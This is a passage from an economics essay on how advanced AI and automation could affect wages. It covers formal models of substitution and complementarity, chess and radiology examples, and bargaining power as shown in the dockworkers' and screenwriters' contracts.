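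Another weakness of the proof is that its "before AGI" economy has no compute at all and no work that machines can do. Thompson and colleagues note that today's economy is already partly automated, and that going from here to full automation might not benefit workers. Wages today could be higher than in either of the two economies that Restrepo compares.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

The path to the new wage depends on what limits AI. If compute is the limit, AI is able to do a job before there is enough compute to make automating it worthwhile. Firms then start with the tasks in each worker's job that need the least compute. Pay falls for a while as workers leave an automated task, recovers once they have moved, and falls again when the next task is automated. Nobody's wage jumps, and total wages rise throughout.

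If algorithms are what limits automation, unused compute is plentiful, and firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose tasks machines still cannot do may earn high wages, because only they can supply something the economy badly needs. When firms automate the last of those tasks, these workers' pay drops at once to *A* × CEU. Restrepo derives both paths for the case where all work is a bottleneck and more compute in one part of the economy raises the value of labour in the others.

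Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and they think it may take a long time. One reason is that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. They also cite a study of computer vision which estimated that, even if costs halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks that machines can already do. In August 2025 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16%, against an average of 62% for people, and they thought that beating people on such tasks might take many orders of magnitude more compute. The best models have since overtaken that human average, which weakens this last reason.

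### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens on the way to full automation. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them and let machines take over steadily harder ones. Capital, which here includes robots and computers, also grows as people save and invest. The outcome in their model depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is, machines can eventually do every task; otherwise, people always have some left.

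Automation first raises wages, because it gives people more machines to work alongside. Later it crowds workers into the few tasks that machines can't do. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need, so some go back to competing directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to the return on a machine. This happens before machines can do every task. If there are ten units of capital for each worker, it happens when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. In one of the paper's illustrations, wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of tasks and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

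The paper simulates four scenarios:

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
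| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over most tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The collapses are consistent with Restrepo's result because the comparisons start from different points. In Korinek and Suh's model, for a given level of technology, the wage rises as automation spreads, then falls, and at full automation ends at exactly its no-automation level. Restrepo compares these two endpoints, while Korinek and Suh compare full automation with a point during the rise, where we are now. With their starting values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, or by nearly two thirds.

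That figure deserves little trust. In a forum post on full automation and wages, the economist Trammell argues that the model's path from today's economy to one with perfect substitutes is arbitrary, and that other equally reasonable paths could lead to almost any final wage. He says that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice. The fall in the labour share is a much more reliable result, since Trammell finds it in almost any economic model of full automation.

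Even an endless supply of human-only tasks does not guarantee good pay. Capital must grow faster than those tasks disappear, or workers are crowded into the tasks that remain. With the paper's numbers, wages rise indefinitely if the share of tasks that are human-only shrinks by less than 18% a year, and they rise fastest when it shrinks by 9%. The paper takes the rate of automation as given, but Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, relays Trammell's objection that high wages are themselves a reason to automate the work that earns them.

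Human tasks are probably not endlessly complex, because the brain has finite computing power. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for instance, involves deciding what one wants, reading the answer and trying again, all of which people did before. Endless complexity is easier to believe in if law or custom reserves some jobs for people, such as judges and priests. In the model, governments can keep wages growing by holding back automation, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

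### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Scarce resources make the outlook worse in this model as well. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. However, they also find that if AI automates research, better technology can start wages growing again after a collapse.

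Barnett's forecast depends on which of these forces is stronger. He thinks technology may keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not for ever, because physical limits constrain what anyone can invent. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers will have to share the same land and energy, and each worker, human or AI, will add less to output.

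For most of history, wages had a floor. If pay fell below what people needed to live, some died, and the shortage of workers pushed pay back up. Once AI can replace people, employers no longer face that shortage. The floor becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. In a January 2025 essay, Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

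In a version of Barnett's model in which landowners receive 10% of output, a fixed supply of land only halves the wage when labour (now mostly AI) and capital both grow a thousandfold and technology stays the same. Trammell likewise thinks this force is weak at present, since natural resources earn a small share of income. But rents rise about 500-fold in the same example, so an hour's pay rents a thousandth as much land as before. A general improvement in technology doesn't change that ratio, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. Whether people could still afford to eat would depend on how much food they could get from much less land.

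Trammell's post also explains why people disagree so much about wages. If a robot can do your job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, nobody would pay you more than the price of that kilowatt-hour. Whether that price is low depends on returns to scale. If the economy has constant returns, a kilowatt-hour now produces a lot of valuable things and is expensive, so your wage need not fall. If returns are decreasing, each new robot leaves less for the others to work with, and your wage falls. Barnett commented that these conditions were almost exactly his own. The two differ mainly in emphasis, though Trammell adds that wages can fall even with constant returns if technology improves robots much faster than the tools people use, because investors will then move their money out of those tools.

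In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect full automation to make most people much better off, thanks to income from other sources. In the earlier essay, though, Barnett said we should not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. In Restrepo's formula, workers earn everything they add to output, but Thompson and colleagues warn that this might stop if the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power.

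## When AI makes human work more valuable

Before wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, they rise, because machines that take over some tasks make people more productive at the rest. Economists call this complementarity. AI *complements* labour if more AI raises the value of an extra hour of human work, and *substitutes* for labour if more AI lowers it. If output *Y* depends on hours of human work *L* and the amount of AI *A*, AI is a complement when ∂*Y*/∂*L*, the value of an extra hour, rises with *A*.

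It is much easier for workers to have a comparative advantage than for AI to make their work more valuable. The doctor in Smith's example keeps a comparative advantage even as cheaper compute drives down the doctor's fee. But the lower fee means an hour of the doctor's work is worth less, so AI is substituting for the doctor.

Working alongside AI isn't enough to make a person's work more valuable either. If a call centre splits its calls evenly between a chatbot and people, a better chatbot makes the next human hire less valuable. AI can also complement people who never use it. If AI makes a town richer and more residents renovate their bathrooms, an hour of a plumber's time becomes more valuable.

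### A surveyor with two tasks

A hypothetical house surveyor spends two hours inspecting each house and six hours writing the report. Clients pay $400 per house, so the surveyor makes $50 an hour. If AI can write the report from the surveyor's notes using $40 of compute, and the price stays the same, the surveyor makes $360 for two hours' work, or $180 an hour.

Some of that gain may disappear even if AI never learns to inspect a house. Each surveyor can now do four times as many surveys, and if clients don't want that many, surveyors will cut their prices to win work. If the price of a survey falls from $200 to $140, their earnings fall from $80 an hour back to $50.

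Now suppose a drone can do the inspection for $20. Machines can then do the whole survey for $60, so a surveyor can charge at most $20 for the two-hour inspection. That works out to $10 an hour, a fifth of what the surveyor made before AI. The writing software still saves six hours of work, but it made the surveyor's inspection more valuable only while a person had to do it.

A rising wage is poor evidence that a job is safe, because pay can peak just before the job disappears. If the drone could inspect only the roof, saving the surveyor an hour at a cost of $10, and a survey still sold for $400, the surveyor would make $350 for the remaining hour.

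In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) work out which improvements in AI help workers when a job needs two kinds of knowledge. One of their examples is patient care, which takes both an accurate diagnosis and a clear conversation with the patient. In their model, AI can take the cases and get help from a person when it can't solve one.

In an invented example, AI can manage 80% of diagnoses but only 20% of conversations, while a doctor can manage 50% and 60%. If the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, AI completes 16% of cases alone, and the doctor's help raises that to 48%. AI asks for help with the 84% of cases it can't complete alone, and the help works in 32 of those 84, or 38%. If AI improves to 90% of diagnoses, the doctor's help works 44% of the time. If it improves to 40% of conversations instead, the help works 24% of the time. An hour of the doctor's help therefore becomes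 more valuable when AI gets better at diagnosis and less valuable when it gets better at conversation.

Ide and Talamàs prove in general that when people and AI work together, workers gain if AI improves at what it already does better than people, and lose if it improves at what it does worse. If AI starts out worse at everything and improves gradually, labour income first falls and may later rise, the reverse of the order in Korinek and Suh's model. Income can rise even after AI becomes better than people at everything, because people take on cases themselves and ask AI for help, and better help lets them finish more cases.

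### Reasons the gain might last

That recovery requires more work worth doing than people and AI can do between them. Ide and Talamàs (2023) make this assumption explicitly in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their main model, compute is plentiful compared with human time, so some AI works without a human partner. But compute is scarce compared with the number of problems worth solving, so it is worth employing everyone, including people who know less than AI does.

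They also consider what happens if compute outgrows the supply of problems. Everyone who knows less than AI then becomes unemployed, and only people who know more still work, on the problems AI can't solve. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* gives the example of a health service with enough computing power to have AI screen every medical issue. It would have no use for staff who knew less than the AI.

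This complicates Smith's idea of protecting wages by keeping compute scarce. In *The Turing Valley*, workers do better when there are more machines than people can help, because the machines' owners then compete for human help and workers receive the whole value of the teamwork. Ide and Talamàs suggest that governments worried about labour income might want to ensure an adequate supply of compute. Together, their two models suggest that workers do best in a middle range, with enough compute for its owners to compete for people's help but not so much that problems run out. Nothing in either model keeps a growing economy in that range. Restrepo avoids the difficulty by assuming constant returns, which in effect means there is always more worth doing.

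David Oks argues that ordinary people need not worry about losing their jobs to AI, and his argument relies on slow human steps in production. Daigle's *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes a passage in which Oks proposes testing whether adding a person to the process can increase or improve its output. Oks calls this comparative advantage, but the test only shows whether the person contributes anything at all, so someone who adds a dollar's worth of output a day passes. For AI to be a complement, the person's contribution must also grow as AI improves.

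Oks argues that the slowest step in a process, its bottleneck, limits the whole process, so that step matters more as the others get faster. Oks uses "bottleneck" to mean a step where people hold things up, which is not how Restrepo uses the word. The economist Ben Jones similarly argues in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)* that automation always leaves bottlenecks that only people can clear.

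One critic of Oks's essay calls this its strongest part but objects that Oks treats bottlenecks as fixed. AI can help remove them, and a new firm built around AI may never have the old approvals and outdated software. The critic thinks the argument is strong until about 2029 and much weaker in the early 2030s. The argument depends on humans continuing to do the slow steps, which looks unlikely for some of them because they consist of people waiting for other people. For example, a manager who leaves a report in their inbox for a week is a bottleneck that a firm could remove by replacing the manager.

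The critic also doubts that most workers can benefit. Payroll data showed that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated the gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

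Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the same technology can help some workers and hurt others, depending on whether it takes over the simple or the expert parts of their jobs. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with the harder problems. Their wages rose by 39% over about four decades, but their numbers fell by 32% because fewer people could do the remaining work. Inventory clerks lost the complicated tracking and pricing and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so their numbers rose by 175% and their wages fell by 13%.

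Autor and Thompson found that when an American occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. They studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and measured how expert each task was by the amount of specialised vocabulary in its description.

Higher pay for the workers who remain does not necessarily mean more demand for human work, though. The accounting clerks' wages rose, but their occupation shrank. Multiplying the changes in wages and employment shows that their total pay fell by about 5%, while the inventory clerks' total pay more than doubled. Part of the accounting clerks' wage gain came from the higher barrier to entry, which benefits people already in the occupation.

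Autor and Thompson say the good outcomes they describe depend on automation staying incomplete. They expect new expertise to appear, and note that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But the new work usually goes to different people than the ones who lost the old work. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still have recognisable jobs in 2030, but less confident about 2040 and 2050, and they take seriously the possibility that human labour will lose all its scarcity value.

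Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, tries to explain why automation would stop. People learn partly from living through situations, as when a teacher senses that a pupil has given up. Notes and recordings may preserve what the teacher did next, but Wong argues that they do not preserve the experience itself, so AI cannot learn this "first-personal" skill from its training data, however much compute it has.

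Wong's model combines first-personal skill, *H*, with the skill that one can learn from records, *D*. In some tasks neither can replace the other. One formula of this kind, giving the two equal weight, is

output = 2/(1/*H* + 1/*D*).

If *H* and *D* are both 1, output is 1. If AI raises *D* to 100, output nearly doubles and a little extra *H* becomes almost four times as valuable, so AI complements first-personal skill. If *H* is zero, output is zero whatever *D* is, so AI alone can never do such a task. Wong calls these tasks the permanent human domain.

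The human advantage is permanent only because the AI's first-personal skill is zero. If an AI had a hundredth of a person's first-personal skill and the same *D* of 1, its output would be about 0.02, and about 50 AIs could match one person. In Restrepo's terms, *α* (the compute needed to match a unit of human work) would drop from infinity to about 50, and AI could take over the task if compute were cheap enough.

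A hundredth seems a low requirement. Wong describes AI's training data as almost entirely text, but cameras can record a pupil's slumped posture, and a system that acts and observes the results can gain its own experience. Wong cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than unaided colleagues to solve a problem that required combining an executive's interview with company data. But both sources can be written down, so the result does not show that a lack of first-hand experience was the cause. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for newer models.

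Wong has better evidence that AI can complement this skill for a time. After IKEA's chatbot began handling about 47% of customer inquiries, the company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, and the new service brought in about €1.3 billion. Since 1950, the prices of health care, education and personal services have risen 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than the prices of consumer goods. Wong expects that gap to widen as AI makes other things cheaper.

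### Ability, preference or law

People can keep a job because machines can't do it well enough, because customers want a person, or because the law requires one. Better machines remove the first reason. The other two can survive any improvement in machines, but they can disappear because of changes that have little to do with technology.

Physical work depends mainly on ability. In Scientific American's *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, the marketing researchers Tuncdogan and Acar see nothing in the theory of computation to stop an AI-guided system from constructing a building by itself. That seems right, but we can't infer from the theory when this will happen or what it will cost. Ide and Talamàs give a reason to expect physical work to change more slowly. A better AI model can run immediately on existing computers, but someone has to fit a robot to its surroundings,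 so old and new robots will probably be used side by side. A plumber may therefore have longer than a paralegal before AI takes over the work, but for the same kind of reason that the surveyor had longer as an inspector than as a writer.

Some customers will still want a person even when a machine does the job better, and AI can increase demand for this work by making customers richer. But tastes can change, and the person a customer wants doesn't have to be a professional. Tuncdogan and Acar suggest that AI could handle the skilled part of care while friends and family provide the human touch for free. A nurse could then lose the job to a relative using AI, even though the patient still prefers a person.

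Law also protects jobs by giving authority to the people who hold them. Tuncdogan and Acar cite GPT-4's 90th-percentile score on the bar exam as a sign that AI can replace lawyers and judges. The score is evidence of ability, but a judge's ruling counts because the law gives the judge authority, which an AI with a perfect score would still lack. Legislators could change that quickly, without any advance in AI. Whether they would depends partly on the protected profession's political influence, so legal protection cannot fully explain why people would keep that influence.

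A legal requirement for human involvement may also protect very little work. If a radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan and the law later requires only a ten-second look and a signature, one radiologist can cover 60 times as many scans. A hospital may need someone to take legal responsibility for its mistakes, but one person can do that for many machines, and the law could make the hospital or the AI's developer liable instead.

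Licensing can even decide whether AI helps or harms a particular group. Autor and Thompson expect AI diagnosis to reduce doctors' pay, because it could let nurse practitioners and physician assistants do work that only doctors do now. They also expect medical guilds to try to block this change. If the guilds succeed, doctors will keep more of their income, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants will lose the chance of a raise.

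Tuncdogan and Acar propose that the last human job will be telling AI what people want. They reason that once a computer understands people completely, it can do anything people can do, so no job will outlast this one. Companies already pay experts to write and grade examples for AI systems. But the last job won't necessarily pay well, because everyone knows their own wants, which makes the supply of workers enormous, and AI companies can learn a good deal by watching what customers choose.

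The case mixes protection based on ability with protection based on authority. People's ability to predict what they want may not protect them, because AI may eventually do it better. Authority is the right to decide what should happen, and Autor and Thompson argue that someone must still choose which problems AI should solve and which values it should pursue. But people could keep that right without being paid to use it, as voters do when they choose a government.

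### Chess teams

Chess shows how long one partnership based on ability lasted. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people play with the help of chess programs, and enthusiasts called these teams "centaurs". *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* covers eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 that let people use computers without restriction. Kasparov concluded from the 2005 results that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working was better than a strong computer alone.

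By then, people playing alone were already losing to engines. Programs running on ordinary desktop computers won decisive matches in 2005 and 2006, the second against the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. So for at least a few years, people who were worse at chess than the machines could still improve a team, provided they could recognise some positions where the engine was wrong or knew which of several engines to trust.

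The end of this period is harder to date. Autor and Thompson say only that it was brief. In games at normal speed, the human contribution had probably faded by the mid-2010s. It may have lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, a review of a 2018 database of such games that the company sold, still described research into openings as a collaboration between human and engine. By May 2025, according to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025), an engine starting without one of its knights could beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, by 14–2 in fast online games. A player who loses with that advantage is unlikely to find many improvements to the engine's moves.

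If human help improved chess engines' play from the late 1990s to the mid-2010s, it did so for between 15 and 20 years. People could remain useful partners to AI for longer in other work, because chess has fixed rules and a clear result, which make it unusually easy for engines to practise. People still watch Nakamura play because they want to see a person do it, even though human moves no longer help engines, but only a small number of players can make a living from that.

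### Radiologists and scientists

Radiology is at an earlier stage. According to Econlib, Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2024 that algorithms had overtaken radiologists at reading chest X-rays, even for uncommon diseases. But radiologists also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. If AI makes readings cheap and doctors order more scans, an hour spent on these other tasks could become more valuable, as the surveyor's inspections did.

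Econlib also argues for leaving them to the radiologist because the same compute could be diagnosing thousands of other scans. This comparative advantage protects the radiologist's pay only while compute is expensive. Under Autor and Thompson's framework, if reading images is the expert part of the job, automating it could let less specialised staff do the rest and push pay down. Licensing rules may be preventing this, so we can't tell from radiologists' continued employment whether their skill or their licence is protecting their work.

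For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average the scientists said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, while about 25% said it was shrinking. AI had sped up some of the computational work, and the bottleneck had moved to physical experiments and checking results. Hall (2026) also reports that AI was less help in the lab, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

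This is what one would expect if AI complemented experimental work. When hypotheses become easier to produce, an extra hour of testing is worth more because there are more promising ideas to choose from. But many of the new hypotheses may be poor, in which case the backlog is mostly a nuisance. The figures are scientists' own estimates, and many of the researchers who collected them work for Google, which sells AI. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that scientists also spend some of the time saved checking AI's output.

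Records of actual use suggest that the checking takes real expertise. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed greater scientific expertise. (Two of the three researchers work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the third is a paid contractor there.)

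AI developers also want to speed up checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Software can already check a formal mathematical proof line by line, but biology and chemistry still need a person or machine to run the experiment, so an hour in the lab may keep gaining value for longer in those fields. However, Codreanu and colleagues' evidence is about backlogs and hours, and a growing backlog does not by itself raise lab workers' pay.

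## Bargaining power and how it differs from being useful

A growing backlog would raise lab workers' pay only if laboratories had to offer more to keep them, and that depends on what each side could do without the other. Economists often model such talks with a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It picks the deal that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. Applied to pay, it gives

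wage = outside option + share × surplus.

The worker's *outside option* is what they get if the talks fail. The *surplus* is the two sides' combined gain from reaching a deal, and the *share* is the fraction of it that goes to the worker.

Suppose an hour of work is worth 100 to an employer, the worker could get 10 elsewhere, and the two sides split the surplus equally. If nobody else can do the work, the surplus is 90 and the wage is 10 + 45 = 55. Now suppose an AI system can do the same work for 30. The employer can buy the AI's work if the talks fail, so it will pay the person at most 30. The surplus falls to 30 − 10 = 20, and the wage falls to 10 + 10 = 20.

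| Cost of the AI replacement | Surplus | Wage | Employer's loss if the worker refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

The worker is equally useful in every row. Even in the last row, the employer still hires them, and they presumably have a comparative advantage in the job, but they can no longer hurt the employer by refusing to work.

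Negotiating harder raises the wage by less as the AI gets cheaper. A union that wins 80% of the surplus instead of half adds 27 to the wage when the employer has no replacement for the worker, 6 when the AI costs 30, and 0.6 when it costs 12. A better outside option can also raise the wage. If the state pays 25 to people without work, the wage rises to 27.50 when the AI costs 30. When the AI costs 12, the employer uses the AI and the worker lives on the 25. That is more than twice what the job would have paid without the state payment, but the worker depends on the state's willingness to keep paying and has nothing to withhold from the employer.

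The formula also holds only if the AI can start immediately. An employer who needs six months to install it loses 100 an hour in the meantime if the worker leaves, so the worker can have a lot of leverage even if the employer already knows exactly how to replace them.

### What if everyone stopped work?

An employer who can easily replace one worker may be helpless if all of them leave. Restrepo's remark that "we would not be missed" is about people leaving in large numbers, and two small formulas show what lies behind it. In an economy like today's, output might be

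*Q*^0.4 × *H*^0.6,

where *Q* is the amount of machinery and compute and *H* is the amount of human work. People earn 60% of the income, about the same as in the United States. If half of them stop working, output falls to 0.5^0.6, or 66%, of its previous level, a loss of 34%. If everyone stops, there is no output at all.

In Restrepo's AGI economy, compute and human work add together instead of multiplying. With 100 units of compute and human work worth another 10, as in the earlier example, output falls by 4.5% if half of us stop working and by 9.1% if we all do.

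People earn a much smaller share of income in the AGI economy, but this is only part of the explanation. If the first formula were *Q*^0.9 × *H*^0.1, people would earn just 10% of income. A strike by half the workforce would then reduce output by only 6.7%, but a strike by 99% would reduce it by 37%, and a strike by everyone would still stop all production.

Wages reflect what one more hour of work adds while everybody else is working. When people and machines make each other more productive, each hour that people withdraw makes the remaining hours more valuable, and the last few are worth far more than anyone's current wage. Workers can therefore have great leverage even when the labour share of income is modest. In the AGI economy, compute replaces the last hour of work as easily as the first, so a general strike would reduce output by exactly the labour share.

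The supplementary work that AI leaves to people doesn't give strikers bargaining power, because in Restrepo's model all of that work together adds less to output than the compute needed to replace it would.

Both formulas probably understate the damage in the first few weeks, since a power station with half its crew may produce nothing, and compute in use elsewhere can't take over a hospital's work overnight. Even a 9.1% fall in output is more than twice the American decline in the recession of 2007–09, so workers in an early AGI economy could still cause a crisis, though they would lose that power as compute grew.

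Some workers today have great leverage even though their total wage bill is small. At the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, about 250 watchmen guard the cargo and check trucks and employees at the gates. They make up about 2% of the workers at the two ports. According to the employers' estimate in MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026), a strike by the watchmen would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo. Schuler's *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike* (2026) reports that more than 110 trade associations urged the two sides to reach a deal in November 2026, as a strike deadline approached. Checking trucks isn't especially difficult, and cameras could probably do a lot of it, but the watchmen have power because of their position at the gates and the time it would take to replace them.

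### Four conditions for leverage

Workers can win terms by refusing to work if:

1. someone needs the work;
2. employers can't quickly replace the people who do it;
3. those people can act together;
4. they can afford to hold out for long enough.

Comparative advantage gets people hired, but being hired is not enough to meet the first condition and doesn't show whether the others are met. The conditions also apply outside the workplace, for instance to citizens who want something from a state.

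Truck drivers at American ports in 2021 and 2022 show what happens when workers can't act together. Goods were piling up and no machine could take over the driving, yet drivers often waited hours or even days, unpaid, to collect a container. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that studies workers' pay, attributes this to trucking's deregulation and loss of unions since the 1970s. Companies had devices in their trucks that could have recorded the waiting time, so they could have paid for it if the drivers had been able to insist. Data annotators, who often work alone from home, are also in a weak position to make demands.

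### The dockworkers' contract

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) shut down container shipping on the US East and Gulf Coasts for three days. Fortune (2025) reported 45,000 strikers, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported 20,000. The employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The two sides left automation until January 2025 and settled it a week before the strike was due to resume.

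The dockworkers met all four conditions. Importers needed the ports, nobody could install new cranes in a week, a single union covered the coast from Maine to Texas, and the workers went without pay for only three days. They also needed the government to stay out of the dispute. American presidents have used the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to intervene in port disputes, but Joe Biden promised not to, despite pressure from business groups. Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the union on automation while the talks were stalled.

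Machines can already do much of this work. At one terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and cranes have entirely replaced human operators. The East Coast dockworkers had leverage because building terminals like that would take a long time, and they used it to get a contract that delays their replacement further.

The signed agreement, USMX's *Master Contract* (USMX is the employers' association), bans fully automated terminals and equipment until it expires on 30 September 2030. It defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", which leaves room for a great deal of automation. It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships, and forbids employers to use AI for clerical work. (Quantum computing is forbidden too.)

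The union can delay most other new technology but cannot refuse it. An employer must negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If that fails, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is final. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to admit the violation, the union may withhold labour.

This is less than the union had asked for. According to The Maritime Executive, the union had declared it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation. The contract permits remotely operated cranes in the yards where containers are stacked, but requires at least one operator for each new crane when the terminal is serving trucks and a ship at the same time. At a semi-automated terminal in New Jersey, one worker could already handle several cranes by video. The new rule limits that practice, but only for cranes that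 terminals install after the signing. Labor Notes points out that even with the extra jobs, semi-automated cranes need less human work than ordinary ones.

The strike also gave employers a reason to automate faster. Labor Notes reports that employers want machines partly to make strikes less effective. High pay also encourages automation, as Trammell argued about wages in general. So a group can use its leverage successfully and lose it sooner as a result.

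West Coast dockworkers, who belong to a different union, had allowed more automation earlier. They later tried to offset this by demanding more staff, but S&P Global reports that they had limited success. Once the machines are working, a union has less labor to withhold when it asks for the jobs back.

One older arrangement may have a better chance of outlasting the jobs. Since 1960, shippers have paid ILA members a royalty on containerised cargo to compensate for the work that containers eliminated. At busy ports, each worker can receive tens of thousands of dollars a year from it. The royalty resembles a dividend, but dockworkers own nothing that entitles them to it. They get it because they could once stop the ships, and they would have to defend it in each new contract.

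### The screenwriters' contract

Screenwriters are a harder case, because a late television series doesn't deprive anyone of necessities. In Restrepo's classification, delivering goods is probably bottleneck work, while literature is probably supplementary. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) still won terms on AI in 2023, after a 148-day strike. Studios can operate for a while using finished programmes and scripts they have already bought, so the writers had to strike for about 50 times as long as the dockworkers did.

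WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms writers got. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. If it hires a writer to improve an AI-generated screenplay, it has to pay the first writer's fee, not the lower fee for a rewrite. In terms of the Nash formula, this rule raises the cost of replacing the writer. An AI draft may cost almost nothing to produce, but it saves the studio very little if the studio then has to pay a writer as though the draft didn't exist.

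Rules about how studios pay for scripts don't oblige them to buy any. In the 2023–24 season, which the strike shortened, there were about 37% fewer series under the guild's contract and 1,319 fewer television writing jobs, according to WGA figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 289,000 jobs in film and video production in October 2022 and about 185,000 in February 2026. Axios (2026) points to the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and productions moving abroad; AI is not the main explanation. The cause makes little difference to writers' leverage, because a strike is less of a threat to a studio that already wants fewer scripts.

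In 2026 the guild reached a new four-year deal without a strike, after less than a month of talks (Ulaby 2026, *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*). The new contract keeps the 2023 terms on AI and adds that a company must notify the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask for a discussion, including about payment, but writers have no right to be paid and cannot veto the license.

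The guild had other priorities, so this isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. Its health fund was in trouble, partly because there were fewer jobs, and the companies are expected to make $280 million in new contributions, according to WGA's summary of the deal. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5% in the first year, compared with about 15% for dockworkers on top pay. Over 90% of those who voted approved the deal, though Screen Daily reports that turnout fell from about 9,000 in 2023 to 4,738. Turnout may have fallen because members were satisfied, tired, or no longer working in the business.

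Screen actors accepted a different kind of protection in 2026. Producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Union leaders expect this to keep AI actors rare. But the test will become easier to pass as AI performers improve, whereas the writers' rule on pay applies no matter how good the AI draft is.

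If Restrepo is right that compute will do most of the bottleneck work, the jobs most likely to stay entirely with people are ones the economy can do without. Workers in those jobs could still organise and save for a long strike, but they would find it much harder to cause the immediate disruption that gives dockworkers their leverage.

### Can institutions make up the difference?

The Economic Policy Institute would draw a more hopeful lesson from the two contracts. It argues that laws and institutions determine the balance of power between workers and employers, and that this balance determines who gains from technology. In its view, American wages grew slowly after 1979 because unions declined, the minimum wage lagged, and governments tolerated high unemployment. Its best evidence is the late 1990s, when the Internet was spreading and productivity was growing fast, yet most workers got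 good raises because unemployment was low and employers had to compete for them.

Its argument relies on what economists call a "range of indeterminacy". Changing jobs takes time and money, so an employer can pay somewhat less than a worker is worth without losing them. Many different wages are therefore compatible with the same level of employment, and where pay falls within this range depends on who has more power. This range would explain why minimum wages can often rise substantially without a noticeable loss of jobs.

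The Nash example also has a range of wages that leave both sides better off than no deal. With no replacement for the worker, the range runs from 10 to 100, so a union or a law can make a large difference. It shrinks to 10 to 30 when the AI costs 30, and to 10 to 12 when the AI costs 12. Institutions can still decide where in the range the wage falls, but a cheaper AI leaves them less room to raise it.

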